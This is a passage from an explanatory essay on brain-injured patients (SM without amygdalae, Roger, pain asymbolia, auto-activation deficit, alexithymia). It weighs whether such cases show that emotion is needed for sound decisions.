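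A better test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Before each round of the squeezing task, researchers could ask the patient whether she ought to work for the other person, and then measure how hard she tried. If she often said yes but made no effort, they would have to rule out competing motives, such as a wish to rest. Repeated trials that required almost no effort would help them do so. The combined test would meet Kennett and Fine's objection, because the patient would be judging what she herself should do at that moment.

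The dispute between Roskies and Cholbi would remain even if the patient sincerely said that she ought to help but showed no inclination to do it. Roskies could call this a moral judgement without motivation, and Cholbi could call it a statement that the patient didn't believe. They could agree about everything she said and did and still disagree about what it takes to make a moral judgement.

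## Damage to the amygdala, insula and cingulate cortex

People with vmPFC damage keep much of their emotion, but other regions are more plausible sources of emotion. Damasio's 1994 theory predicts that damage to the amygdala or the anterior cingulate weakens every kind of emotion, and some scientists have called the insula the source of all human feeling. If a brain injury can remove emotion altogether, it has most likely done so in the few people who have lost these regions on both sides of the brain.

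### SM and the snakes

A woman known as SM has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that destroyed both her amygdalae. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. She has trouble recognising fear in other people's faces and doesn't learn to fear things that come before something unpleasant.

*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs, Damasio and colleagues, 2011) describes the researchers' attempts to frighten SM. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But in an exotic pet shop she held a snake for more than three minutes, touched its flicking tongue and said, "This is so cool!" She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her they could bite, and someone had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to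 10, and she attributed her behaviour to curiosity.

At Halloween the team took her to a haunted house with five women she didn't know. SM led the way down the dark corridors and called to the others to follow. When actors dressed as monsters appeared, the other women screamed, but SM laughed or tried to chat, and she frightened one actor by poking the monster's head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout, though she said she was as excited as she would be on a rollercoaster. The situation was similar to Damasio's example of a scream from behind.

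SM felt other emotions. The researchers showed her ten frightening film clips among others meant to cause disgust, anger, sadness, happiness or surprise. She laughed at the happy clips, shouted in revulsion at the disgusting ones and reported strong feelings that matched each clip. The frightening clips entertained her, and she asked for the title of one so that she could rent it. She said most people would find them scary, so she understood what fear is.

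Three times a day for three months, SM rated on a handheld computer how strongly she felt each of 50 emotions. In 156 entries she consistently gave the lowest possible rating to only six: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the amygdala's role in emotion is specific to fear, and that it is "simply false" to call SM emotionless. The diary clearly supports the second conclusion but fits the first less well, because guilt and shame are not kinds of fear. However, no healthy people kept the same diary, and some might also go three months without feeling guilty. Either way, SM has kept far more emotion than Damasio's 1994 theory predicted.

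Her fearlessness has probably harmed her. She lives in a poor area with a lot of crime, where people have threatened her with a knife and a gun, and she once nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She remembers being upset and angry but not afraid. The researchers report that she has great difficulty noticing threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations. Like Elliot, she has normal intelligence and can say what she ought to avoid, but she approaches it anyway. Her case is better evidence than his that a missing emotion can spoil practical judgement, because the loss is clearer and her mistakes are the kind that a lack of fear would produce. It concerns only one emotion, though, and her neighbourhood must account for some of the danger.

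### Panic without an amygdala

The 2011 paper predicted that SM could still fear danger inside her own body, such as a heart attack, because signals of such danger could reach the brainstem without going through the amygdala. The team tested this by asking SM and two identical twin women with the same disease to take one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. This gas makes people feel that they are suffocating and sets off a brief panic in some.

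SM was calm beforehand but cried for help within seconds of breathing in carbon dioxide, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). All three women with amygdala damage gasped and tried to tear off their masks as their hearts raced. They described the feeling as panic and said it was completely new to them. Only three of 12 healthy people panicked. John Wemmie, the senior researcher, had expected the women to stay calm because he had found that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide in mice.

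Many of the healthy participants started to sweat, and their hearts sped up, just before they inhaled the gas. The three women showed neither sign of fear, much as people with vmPFC damage don't start to sweat before risky choices in the Iowa Gambling Task.

The experiment suggests that SM has lost the usual trigger for fear but not the capacity for it. In most people, the sight of a snake or an attacker reaches the amygdala, which sets off the racing heart, the urge to escape and the feeling of fear. SM sees the snake clearly, but the sight doesn't start this process, whereas carbon dioxide started it by another route.

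In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) tested the twins again with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that speeds up the heart by acting on the body rather than directly on the brain. Both twins became anxious, and one had a panic attack. An injection of salt water had no such effect. The twin who panicked felt extremely breathless. Her sister's heart pounded, but she reported no breathlessness. The 15 healthy women given the same dose all reported breathlessness, and four of them panicked.

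The drug sped up the twins' hearts about as much as other people's, but they needed a larger dose before they noticed any change. The amygdala may therefore help people to sense changes in their own bodies. The University of Iowa team had also suggested that the amygdala normally holds panic back, since all three patients panicked when they inhaled the gas and most healthy people didn't. The evidence for that is weak because two of the three were identical twins and only one of the twins panicked after the drug.

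Someone who has never been afraid as an adult may not know whether a new sensation is fear. The British Psychological Society raised this doubt about the carbon dioxide experiment, but noted that SM talks about fear and anxiety appropriately. Her cry for help and the struggle with the masks are also good evidence that she was afraid.

Some scientists think the amygdala doesn't produce the feeling of fear. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux told Nature (2013) that it contributes to people's responses to threats, but that there is "very little evidence that it generates the conscious experience of fear". The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett says in the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes* that people don't need the amygdala to feel or perceive fear. She thinks it helps them attend to the whites of other people's widened eyes. Her claim is hard to reconcile with SM's behaviour in the pet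 shop, at least for threats from outside the body. But SM may not be typical. According to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear in others normally, and at least one showed a normal range of emotion.

### Fearless but not cold

SM does not seem callous, although researchers have linked poor amygdala function to psychopathy. She once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger while living in poverty herself, and she walked several miles through a thunderstorm to comfort a friend. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) recount these stories in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* and report an experiment on 21 people with damage to one amygdala.

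The researchers gave the amygdala patients the same choice between a child's feelings and appearance that they had given to people with vmPFC damage. The amygdala patients chose feelings 43% of the time, compared with 39% for people with damage elsewhere and 52% for healthy people. These differences were not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the amygdala patients to choose feelings more often than the others, as SM's generosity might suggest. But each patient still had one working amygdala, which could have made up for the damaged one.

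*The Amygdala and Politics* describes a different result in people with Urbach-Wiethe disease whose damage was limited to the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides. They were less generous than healthy people, and their generosity dropped more sharply toward people they were less close to. The disease's effect on generosity may therefore depend heavily on which part of the amygdala it destroys. SM's kindness could also be a trait she would have had without the disease.

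### Roger and the ice water

A man known as Roger has lost much more. In 1980, when he was 28, the herpes simplex virus infected his brain. It destroyed his amygdalae completely, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and 90% of his insula. He also lost both hippocampi and much of the inner prefrontal cortex. He can no longer smell or taste, has great difficulty forming new memories, and remembers little of the ten years before his illness. Yet his intelligence, language, attention and working memory are normal.

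When healthy people are in pain, brain scans reliably show activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate. Many researchers concluded that this activity makes pain unpleasant. If they were right, Roger should be able to feel that something is hot or sharp without being distressed by it.

Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested this with ice water. On four days, Roger put one hand into water at 0°C and tried to keep it there as long as he could. Before each test he put the same hand into warm water at 33°C. A curtain hid the tank, and no one told him which temperature to expect. Because of his amnesia, the researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds.

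| Measure | Warm water | Ice water | Healthy men in ice water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before withdrawing the hand | Never withdrew it (limit 3 minutes) | 87 seconds on average (37 to 151) | 185 seconds on average (25 to 300) |
| Pain rating from 0 to 10 | At or near 0 | Peaked at 10 on three days and 8.7 on the other | Mostly lower than Roger's |
| Face showing signs of pain | 0% of the time | 36% of the time | Expressions about as strong as Roger's |
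| Heart rate | Steady or falling | Rose during the first minute | Not compared |

Roger rated how intense the pain was on two of the days and how unpleasant it was on the other two. His ratings were extreme on both scales. The researchers had explained the difference by comparing intensity to a radio's volume and unpleasantness to how annoying the radio is. He understood the distinction well, and when an interviewer asked for something painful that didn't bother him, he mentioned pricking his finger for his diabetes tests, because he has to do it.

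The experiment is strong evidence that Roger suffers when he is in pain, because his ratings, face, voice and heart all showed it. The expert who scored his face from silent video did not know which kind of water he was in. It is less certain that he suffers more than other people. Feinstein and colleagues think he may, and suggest that the lost regions normally help to control pain. His cries were unusually loud and frequent, and on the last day he gave up after 37 seconds, when 90% of the healthy men still had a hand in the water. But the healthy men's times varied so much that Roger's average was less than one standard deviation below theirs. They were also younger, with an average age of 29, while he was 55.

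### Spared tissue and decades of recovery

The small part of Roger's insula that survives is unlikely to do much, so it probably doesn't explain why he still finds pain unpleasant. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, examined this tissue with several kinds of scan and found it highly abnormal and largely disconnected from the rest of the brain.

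Recovery is harder to rule out. Roger had lived with his injury for more than 25 years before the ice-water test, and other parts of his brain may have taken over. Feinstein and colleagues think this likely, since an animal that doesn't mind pain won't live long. They argue that if other regions can take over, the lost ones were not necessary for feeling pain. This is correct in the strict sense of "necessary", but it doesn't show that the insula and cingulate have little to do with the unpleasantness of pain in intact brains, or that Roger felt pain normally in the weeks after his illness. The researchers scanned him while he was in pain to find out which regions he uses now, but he moved too much for the images to be usable.

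The experiment also tested only pain, and a person can strongly dislike ice water without feeling guilt or grief. Roger told the interviewer that you can't put a bandage on emotional pain, because you can't find the spot. The remark suggests that he understands such feelings, but it doesn't show how strongly he has them.

### Roger's view of himself

Many neuroscientists had also thought that people need the insula, anterior cingulate and inner prefrontal cortex to be aware of themselves. Roger's self-awareness therefore affects how much to trust his reports of his feelings.

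Philippi's team secretly marked the patient's nose with black eye shadow while wiping it with a tissue, and sat him in front of a mirror 15 minutes later. He rubbed the mark off at once and wondered how it got there, according to Scientific American's *Self-Awareness with a Simple Brain*. He almost always recognised himself in photographs, but sometimes failed to when his face was shown without hair or clothes. Tickling felt stronger to him when someone else did it. When he dragged a box across a computer screen, he could tell whether he or the program was controlling it.

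The researchers also interviewed Roger at length. Asked to describe himself, he said, "I am just a normal person with a bad memory," according to the University of Iowa's *New study points to a complex, diffuse patchwork of brain pathways* (2012). David Rudrauf, one of the researchers, said that, according to earlier research, Roger "should be a zombie."

These results show that Roger knows who he is and can reflect on his own mind. It's less clear how accurately he judges his own character. He rated his personality consistently over a year, but that could be because his amnesia keeps him from revising an old view of himself. His reports of pain are more reliable, since his bodily responses and behaviour matched them.

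Neither experiment tested his decision-making. Even if they had, his case could not show whether damaged emotion impairs practical reasoning, because a man who forgets what happened yesterday would struggle to run his own life whatever he felt.

### Feeling without an insula

Damasio's theory had given the insula an important part in feeling, but he later argued that people can feel without it. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, studied another patient, in whom the same kind of infection had destroyed both insulae, and reported that "all aspects of feeling were intact". *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* quotes an interview, presented by Damasio, with a patient who had lost both insulae. When the interviewer suggested that the patient's mind belonged to somebody else, the patient asked when the brain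 transplant had taken place.

Damasio and colleagues argue that feeling begins in the brainstem. Signals about the state of the body arrive there first, through the nerves and the blood, and groups of cells there map them in detail. The signals then go on to the insula, the cingulate and the somatosensory cortex, which represents touch and body position. On this account, the brainstem produces basic feelings, and the cortex mainly connects them with thinking, including imagination and decisions. Someone could therefore lose a large area of cortex and still have feelings, but use them poorly when making decisions. Many people with vmPFC damage seem to be in roughly that position.

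Roger's brainstem is largely intact, which fits the theory. The behaviour of some children with hydranencephaly, a rare disorder in which fluid-filled sacs replace the brain's two hemispheres, also fits it. Most children with the disorder die within a year, but Scientific American reports that a few have lived for years, and that they smile, laugh, cry, recognise familiar people and prefer some kinds of music.

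But the children cannot say what they feel, and people with pseudobulbar affect can laugh and cry without the matching emotion. Roger's case also has other possible explanations. Feinstein and colleagues list several regions that might support his pain, including the thalamus, a relay station near the centre of the brain, and the somatosensory cortex, most of which survived. An earlier experiment had found that he needed this cortex to sense his own heartbeat. Together the two patients are strong evidence that people can feel without an insula, but they don't show that the brainstem alone would be enough.

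The insula still seems to affect at least one bodily urge, appetite, even if other regions can produce feelings without it. *Lesions involving the insula are associated with reduced appetite and weight loss* (2026) reports that, among 358 people with brain lesions, those whose damage included the insula tended to have smaller appetites.

### Pain that people don't mind

The best-known evidence on the other side is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people seem to feel pain but not to mind it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described it in 1928 in a woman who had trouble with language, injured herself and was indifferent to painful stimuli. The philosopher Nikola Grahek later made it famous as a case of severe pain that isn't unpleasant at all. If he was right, an injury can remove the distress of pain and leave the sensation.

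Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, reported six patients who could recognise a painful stimulus but hardly reacted to it. Five did not react to verbal threats either. The patients seemed unconcerned about their condition and unable to learn to protect themselves. The insula was damaged in all six, and the researchers suggested that this damage had cut the sensory areas off from the regions that produce emotion.

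Roger is missing most of both insulae and minds pain very much, while these patients had damage on only one side and were indifferent to pain. The two findings can be reconciled because the patients' strokes often reached neighbouring areas, including the secondary somatosensory cortex, and damage there may have caused the indifference. Berthier's team also tested them soon after their strokes, whereas Roger had had decades to recover. According to Feinstein and colleagues, no one has since repeated the team's finding in people with insula damage.

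Surgeons have destroyed parts of the anterior cingulate to relieve chronic pain, and early reports described patients who still felt the pain but worried about it less. Most of these studies had no proper comparison group. In a later study, most patients reported only mild improvement after a year. The only two studies to measure patients' responses to painful heat and cold after the operation found that the heat and cold felt more intense and more unpleasant than before. Larger injuries that include the cingulate can leave people mute, almost motionless and indifferent to pain, but because these patients hardly react to anything, their indifference is poor evidence about pain in particular.

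Doctors have reported only about 30 cases of asymbolia, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. Many of the patients could not use language normally, and some said that a pinprick did not hurt. Partly for these reasons, the philosophers Griffith and Kind argue in *Pain asymbolia is not pain* (2023) that the evidence does not show that the patients are in pain. They also think the usual interpretation contradicts itself. If pain by its nature includes both a sensation and distress, a sensation without distress cannot be pain.

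Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, answer that pain may have typical features without any essential ones. Humans typically have kidneys, but someone who has lost both and lives on dialysis is still human. Likewise, pain that doesn't distress the person feeling it could be an unusual kind of pain. They add that some patients with no language problems described what they felt as pain. Patients given morphine also often say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them, much as the man with facial pain told Damasio after his operation.

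The reply removes the contradiction but leaves the clinical evidence weak, as Duval and Klein largely accept. In *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, they ask whether the condition is a specific loss or one symptom of a wider disorder. Klein favours the wider view, on which the patients no longer care about the safety of their bodies in general. The five who ignored threats fit this view better than the view that only their pain was affected. A talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference, AAP (2026), discussed a recent patient whose case may help, because doctors had examined the patient with a full set of modern techniques. Until there are more such cases, the evidence from Roger is better, since researchers measured his pain in several ways and compared it with other people's.

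If the asymbolia patients did feel pain without minding it, their trouble learning to protect themselves resembles SM's trouble with dangerous people and animals. In both cases, the person knew something was harmful but lacked the distress that makes most people avoid it.

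## Loss of drive, apathy and difficulty naming feelings

SM kept most of her emotions without an amygdala, and Roger, whose anterior cingulate is also gone, talks freely and suffers when he is in pain. The people who come closest to having no emotion at all are awake and understand what others say to them, but left alone they do almost nothing, and some say that nothing goes through their minds. Their injuries are usually in the inner wall of the frontal lobes or in the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum and helps start actions.

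### Awake, silent and still

Damasio describes a woman he calls Mrs. T, whose stroke damaged the upper and inner parts of both frontal lobes. She suddenly stopped moving and speaking, a condition called akinetic mutism. She lay in bed with her eyes open and her face blank, though she could pull up the bedcovers with a normal movement. After much coaxing she might say her name or the name of her town. Damasio's insistent questions never upset her, and she showed no worry about herself.

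Mrs. T recovered over the following months and was certain that she had not been frantic inside and unable to show it, as a person in this state could be. She said that nothing had stopped her from talking, but "I really had nothing to say". Damasio concludes that she had not really been thinking and, as far as he could tell, had felt nothing.

This is the closest case in Damasio's book to a person without emotion, but the evidence is one patient's recollection. While she was ill, he couldn't tell whether she remembered even the events that had brought her to hospital, and someone who stored few memories of those weeks would recall no anguish even if she had felt it. He mentions no recordings of her sweating or heartbeat. The case is also weak evidence of how losing feeling affects reasoning, because her speech, movement, attention and thought all failed together.

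Damasio thinks the anterior cingulate supplies the energy for both movement and thought, because the brain's systems for emotion, attention and working memory meet there. Roger's case suggests that losing the cingulate isn't enough to cause Mrs. T's condition, though he had decades to recover. The damage in Damasio's patients also reached neighbouring areas that control movement.

A much smaller injury deep in the brain can have a similar effect. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* (2026) describes a patient whose main symptom was akinetic mutism after a stroke in the globus pallidus on both sides of the brain. The globus pallidus carries most of the output of the basal ganglia. The patient had none of the usual movement problems, so a doctor could easily have suspected a psychiatric illness. Tears in both carotid arteries, perhaps from a neck massage,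 probably caused the stroke.

### Auto-activation deficit

In the early 1980s the French neurologist Laplane and his colleagues described two people who could move and think normally but hardly ever did either unprompted. One had reacted badly to a wasp sting, and the other had inhaled carbon monoxide. The condition is now called auto-activation deficit, though some neurologists prefer "athymhormia" or "loss of psychic self-activation".

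The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars (2002), in *Empty mind*, quotes case descriptions that Laplane and Dubois published. One man lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and explained, "I am waiting for a light." Another stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, retells the case of a 19-year-old woman in Corsica whose parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning to rest. After sunset they found her in the same place. On another day she got badly sunburnt because she didn't follow the shade of her umbrella as it moved.

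One of Habib's own patients was a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening and good food. Tiny strokes had damaged the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, on both sides of his brain. "I have no go," he said. He ate without appetite and did things only because he ought to. For seven years he sat in silence at his appointments until Habib asked him a question, which he answered briefly and sensibly. When Habib asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

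Many, but not all, of these patients describe the same emptiness. Of 13 people with the syndrome who took part in a sleep study, six reported a complete mental blank while awake and one a partial blank. When researchers woke them from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, only four reported any dream, compared with 92% of healthy people. The patients' dreams were short and had no emotional content.

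These patients often keep their intellect. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues (1989) reported eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities. The businessman stung by the wasp did almost nothing all day, yet he could play bridge at a high level when someone got him started. Some patients do poorly on particular tests, though. The professor had a normal memory and high intelligence, but he failed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Elliot had passed. After 50 attempts he had not found the first rule.

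Some patients also repeat one pointless activity. One of Laplane's patients felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine. So the syndrome can suppress nearly all the activity a person would choose and still leave, or even create, a compulsion.

### Why a small injury can stop so much

Habib traces the syndrome to a loop of connections that carries signals about what matters to a person. The loop runs from the anterior cingulate to the lower part of the striatum, then to the globus pallidus and the thalamus, and back to the cingulate. He argues that a break at any point in the loop, on both sides of the brain, disconnects what a person values from what they do.

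The locations of the injuries support his view. Similar symptoms have followed damage to the caudate on one side of the brain and the pallidum on the other. One of his patients had a stroke in the right caudate and became inactive only years later, after a second stroke cut the fibres leading to the striatum on the opposite side.

Laplane preferred a simpler explanation, that the basal ganglia keep the frontal cortex active and it becomes less active without them. Brain scans showed low activity in the prefrontal cortex of seven of the eight patients. But Habib found normal blood flow in the frontal cortex of his first patient, a retired police officer with the same syndrome.

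If the whole frontal cortex is underactive, the patients may have little emotion because they have little mental activity of any kind. If Habib is right, they may still register that something is good or bad, but that signal doesn't lead to action.

### Can anything still move them?

Laplane and Dubois reported that their patients responded appropriately to good and bad news, but only briefly before returning to a neutral state. This is strong evidence that at least these patients had not lost all emotion, because someone who is pleased by good news, even for a minute, has appraised it and felt something about it.

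*Disconnecting force from money* reports a more direct test, with 13 people who had auto-activation deficit and 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. In one task, the researchers told participants how hard to squeeze a handle. In another, participants could win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. Those with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients, and the two groups' skin conductance responses to the money were no different. But those with auto-activation deficit squeezed no harder for a large sum than for a small one.

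The researchers conclude that the injury disconnects action from the emotional evaluation of a reward, which fits Habib's explanation well. The results are weaker evidence that the evaluation itself was normal. Parkinson's disease often causes apathy and can blunt bodily responses, so the two groups may have had similar skin responses because both were abnormal.

LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, is the strongest candidate for a patient without emotion. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) report in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* that he survived a heroin overdose that stopped his circulation, spent 15 days in a coma and woke up inert. He said that his mind was completely empty and that he had no feelings, though he might have some if something exceptionally intense happened. His doctors could not provoke any sign of emotion.

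Even LD's case doesn't prove that he had no emotion. Riveros and colleagues report no recordings of his skin or heart while they tried to provoke him, and his face and voice were unreliable signs of emotion because the injury had flattened his speech and later stiffened his face. He had also conceded that a strong enough event might still move him. His doctors established only that ordinary situations caused no emotion that he or they could detect.

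### Drugs that act on dopamine

Dopamine, which is plentiful in the basal ganglia, helps people make an effort when they expect a reward. Doctors have therefore tried drugs that raise dopamine levels or imitate dopamine. These drugs helped one well-studied patient a great deal but did not help LD.

KD was a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged the inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) report in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* that he had been exuberant and sociable before the strokes. Afterwards he lost his job and didn't bother to claim unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but when he moved house he never set up his music system. His IQ was normal, and he did not score as depressed on three standard scales.

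The researchers measured how quickly he moved his eyes to a target on the left or right. Only one side paid money, and which side paid changed from time to time. Healthy people looked slightly faster towards the side that paid.

| | Paying side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 206 ms | 219 ms |
| KD, no drug | 235 ms | 236 ms |
| KD, after his first dose of levodopa | 211 ms | 238 ms |
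| KD, after 12 weeks of levodopa | 206 ms | 242 ms |
| KD, on ropinirole | 183 ms | 208 ms |

Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, made KD respond to money within an hour. After eight weeks his apathy had improved moderately. Ropinirole, which acts on dopamine receptors directly, helped him more. He talked more freely, took an interest in events around him and found a job. His score for lack of initiative and interest fell from 8 to 4 out of 12, which is within the normal range.

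Practice can't explain the change in his eye movements, because the preference for the rewarded side disappeared when he stopped taking the drugs for four weeks. It is harder to be confident that the drugs improved his life, because Adam and colleagues describe no placebo treatment for KD and don't say whether his apathy returned during the break.

LD took up to 750 mg of levodopa a day, more than twice KD's dose, with no visible effect, and his doctors stopped it. One plausible reason for the difference is that KD's striatum was intact, so the drug could act there, while LD had extensive damage to the putamen, which is part of the striatum. Yet three years after his overdose, LD had improved a good deal. He chose films, went shopping, dreamed again and reported more emotion. If he had been taking a new drug at the time, his doctors might well have credited it with the improvement.

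### Reasoning with nothing to set it going

Auto-activation deficit shows that people can keep the ability to reason but lose the drive to start using it. The businessman could work out how to play a hand of bridge, but he would not have gone looking for a game. If the woman with the missed mortgage payments had this syndrome, she could read the letter and explain the consequences when her brother asked, but without his question she might sit beside it until evening. A question gives the patient a goal as well as a push to start, so normal answers to a doctor don't show that she could decide for herself what to think about.

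This is a different failure from Elliot's. He started one venture after another, whereas these patients would not have begun.

Drive and reasoning can also recover separately. Habib describes a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus, one on each side. At first he had trouble with memory, abstract reasoning and drive. Within a year the reasoning problems had gone, but he was still as passive as before and had no interest in his business. LD's scores for lost drive and emotional indifference, by contrast, improved by about three-quarters between 15 and 36 months after his overdose, while his planning and card-sorting remained poor.

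Riveros and colleagues attribute LD's recovery to the location of the damage, which was worse in the upper part of his basal ganglia than in the lower part, where the circuits for motivation run. Two cases with different injuries can't establish whether this anatomical explanation is right, but they are good evidence that emotion can recover without reasoning, and reasoning without emotion.

### Telling lost emotion from lost initiative

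Doctors usually judge emotion by what a person does unprompted, such as complaining, smiling at visitors or asking for a favourite meal. Someone who starts nothing will do none of these, whatever they feel. The police officer and the professor also had stiff, inexpressive faces, as people with Parkinson's disease often do. Habib writes of an "apparent flatness" of affect because he thinks the blunted expression is permanent but the experience of emotion may survive.

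Some of his own observations suggest otherwise. The police officer could go more than a day without asking for food, which might be a failure to start. But when someone gave him a meal, he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as those he used to like. The professor said he did things "without any liking". A failure to start would not by itself change the pleasure of eating, so these two men had probably lost some feeling as well.

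Other people with brain injuries clearly still want things. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin. A family that sees only the inaction may conclude that the person no longer cares.

Apathy also resembles depression, but Habib distinguishes the two because depressed people are sad and dwell on bad thoughts, while people with auto-activation deficit report neither sadness nor much thought of any kind. He cites a survey of British neurologists and psychiatrists in which fewer than half believed that disorders of drive were separate from depression.

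Rating scales often fail to separate loss of drive from loss of emotion. An influential definition of apathy by Marin, which Habib quotes, combines less goal-directed action, less interest and weaker emotion. *Neuroanatomy of post-stroke depression* likewise counted slowness in getting started and reduced emotional processing towards a single motivation score. High scores were associated with damage to the orbital and dorsolateral cortex and the basal ganglia, among other areas. But two patients could get the same score for different reasons, one because she no longer cared about her garden and the other because she could not get started on tending it.

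A better test would provide the prompt that the patient cannot generate alone, such as a meeting with an old friend, a loved piece of music or a real loss. It would record responses in the face, heart and skin as well as what the patient says. If emotion appears but fades when the prompting stops, as Laplane and Dubois reported, the patient can still have emotions but has lost initiative and perhaps the ability to sustain them.

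### How common these changes are after a stroke or head injury

Complete inertia is rare, but milder apathy is among the most common results of brain injury. Pooled results from many studies suggest that roughly one person in three is apathetic after a stroke. Uncontrolled crying or laughing affects perhaps one in six stroke patients in the first months and becomes less common later. Estimates of apathy and irritability after a head injury range from about a fifth of patients to more than two-thirds, so no single figure is reliable.

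Much of the variation in reported rates comes from how researchers count. Some ask patients, who may not notice the change, and others ask relatives or rely on a clinician's rating. Studies also use different cut-off scores and recruit from different places, such as rehabilitation units, where cases are more severe than in a general hospital.

Researchers report different rates of abulia, a marked loss of initiative, even after damage to the same brain region. Bhatia and Marsden (1994), in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, found abulia in 28% of patients with damage to the caudate, compared with 10% of those with damage to the putamen and pallidum. Another 11% of the caudate patients had disinhibition, which sometimes alternated with abulia. In a later series that Habib cites, 15 of 25 patients with caudate strokes (60%) had abulia, but that team's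 definition included fatigue and slowness to answer questions, which are common soon after any stroke.

Opposite changes can also occur in one person. Habib has seen patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes who were both profoundly uninterested in things and far too familiar with people.

Strokes on the right side of the brain can produce another kind of calm. Some people whose left side is paralysed don't recognise that anything is wrong, a condition called anosognosia. Damasio writes that emotion and feeling are "nowhere to be found" in these patients. He reports that they take news of a major stroke or a spreading cancer calmly or with dark jokes, while people with matching damage on the left side of the brain react normally.

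Damasio's own example, the American Supreme Court judge William O. Douglas, doesn't bear this out. After such a stroke in 1975, Douglas dismissed his paralysis as a myth, claimed to be kicking long field goals with the paralysed leg, and checked himself out of hospital to return to the court. He refused to resign and, after he was forced to, often behaved as if he were still a judge there. A man with no emotion probably wouldn't have fought so hard to keep his job. Part of the calm may come from ignorance, since someone who believes his leg works has no reason to be upset about it. Damasio answers that some patients do foresee the consequences and still don't seem to suffer, which is harder to explain by ignorance.

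### Feelings without names

Alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, is another common result of head injury. Researchers usually measure it with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, on which people rate how well 20 statements about understanding and describing their feelings apply to them. In some studies, more than half of patients score above the cut-off, several times the rate in people without a brain injury.

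To say that she is afraid, the woman with the bank letter has to notice that her heart is racing, connect this with the letter rather than with her coffee, and find a word for it. Brain injury can disrupt any of these steps while her heart still races. She may then honestly tell a doctor that she feels nothing in particular. The twins without amygdalae had trouble with the first step, as they were less sensitive than other people to changes in their own hearts.

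Such a person may have a bodily emotion with no feeling, or a feeling that she can't identify. Neither what she says nor recordings of her skin and heart will show which. Her behaviour may be the best clue. If she keeps hiding letters from the bank but opens the others, the bank's letters still matter to her, even if she says they don't.

One weakness of the questionnaire is that it asks people to judge their own ability to judge their feelings. People who know they are often confused about their emotions will score high, but someone equally confused who has poor insight may score normally. High scores are also common in depression, which often follows a head injury, and people with damaged language may have trouble with the words but not with the feelings.

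People with alexithymia and people with auto-activation deficit can therefore both say "I don't feel anything", but for different reasons. The professor's mind was empty until someone spoke to him, so he may have had little to report, whereas a person with alexithymia may feel plenty but be unable to say what it is. The patient's answer in a quiet consulting room could mean either, so a doctor needs to see how the patient reacts when something important happens.

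## From damaged emotion to no emotion: does the argument hold?

Popular accounts of brain injury seldom distinguish lost feeling from lost drive or a lack of words for feelings. George Monbiot (1996), a journalist who had just heard Damasio lecture in Oxford, wrote in the Guardian that people who lose the vmPFC have "a lack of feelings or emotions", cannot make good or timely decisions, and can take hours to choose which of two doors to enter. He concluded that if Damasio is right, wisdom is inseparable from emotion.

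### The argument in steps

Written out, the popular argument runs:

1. After the injury, the patients have no emotion.
2. Their other mental abilities are intact.
3. They cannot make good decisions, or cannot decide at all.
4. They fail because the emotion is missing.
5. Therefore people need emotion to decide.

The claim that the patients have no emotion is false. Elliot had flashes of anger, relatives of other patients complain of irritability, and the patients in the regret experiment reacted more strongly to their winnings and losses than healthy people did. Some people with auto-activation deficit come much closer to having no emotion, but they hardly start anything, so they are not the patients the argument is about.

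The claim that everything except emotion is intact is true of intelligence tests and most short problems, but not of shopping errands, imagining the future or some kinds of memory.

The claim that these patients cannot decide is also too strong. People with vmPFC damage choose between two puppies as quickly as other people, and the patients in the investment game, about half of whom had this kind of damage, made better bets than healthy people. Gage kept a demanding job for years. The patients do have serious difficulty managing open-ended decisions over weeks and months.

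Step 4 is the causal claim, and it needs its own evidence. Finding altered emotion and bad decisions in the same person doesn't show that one caused the other.

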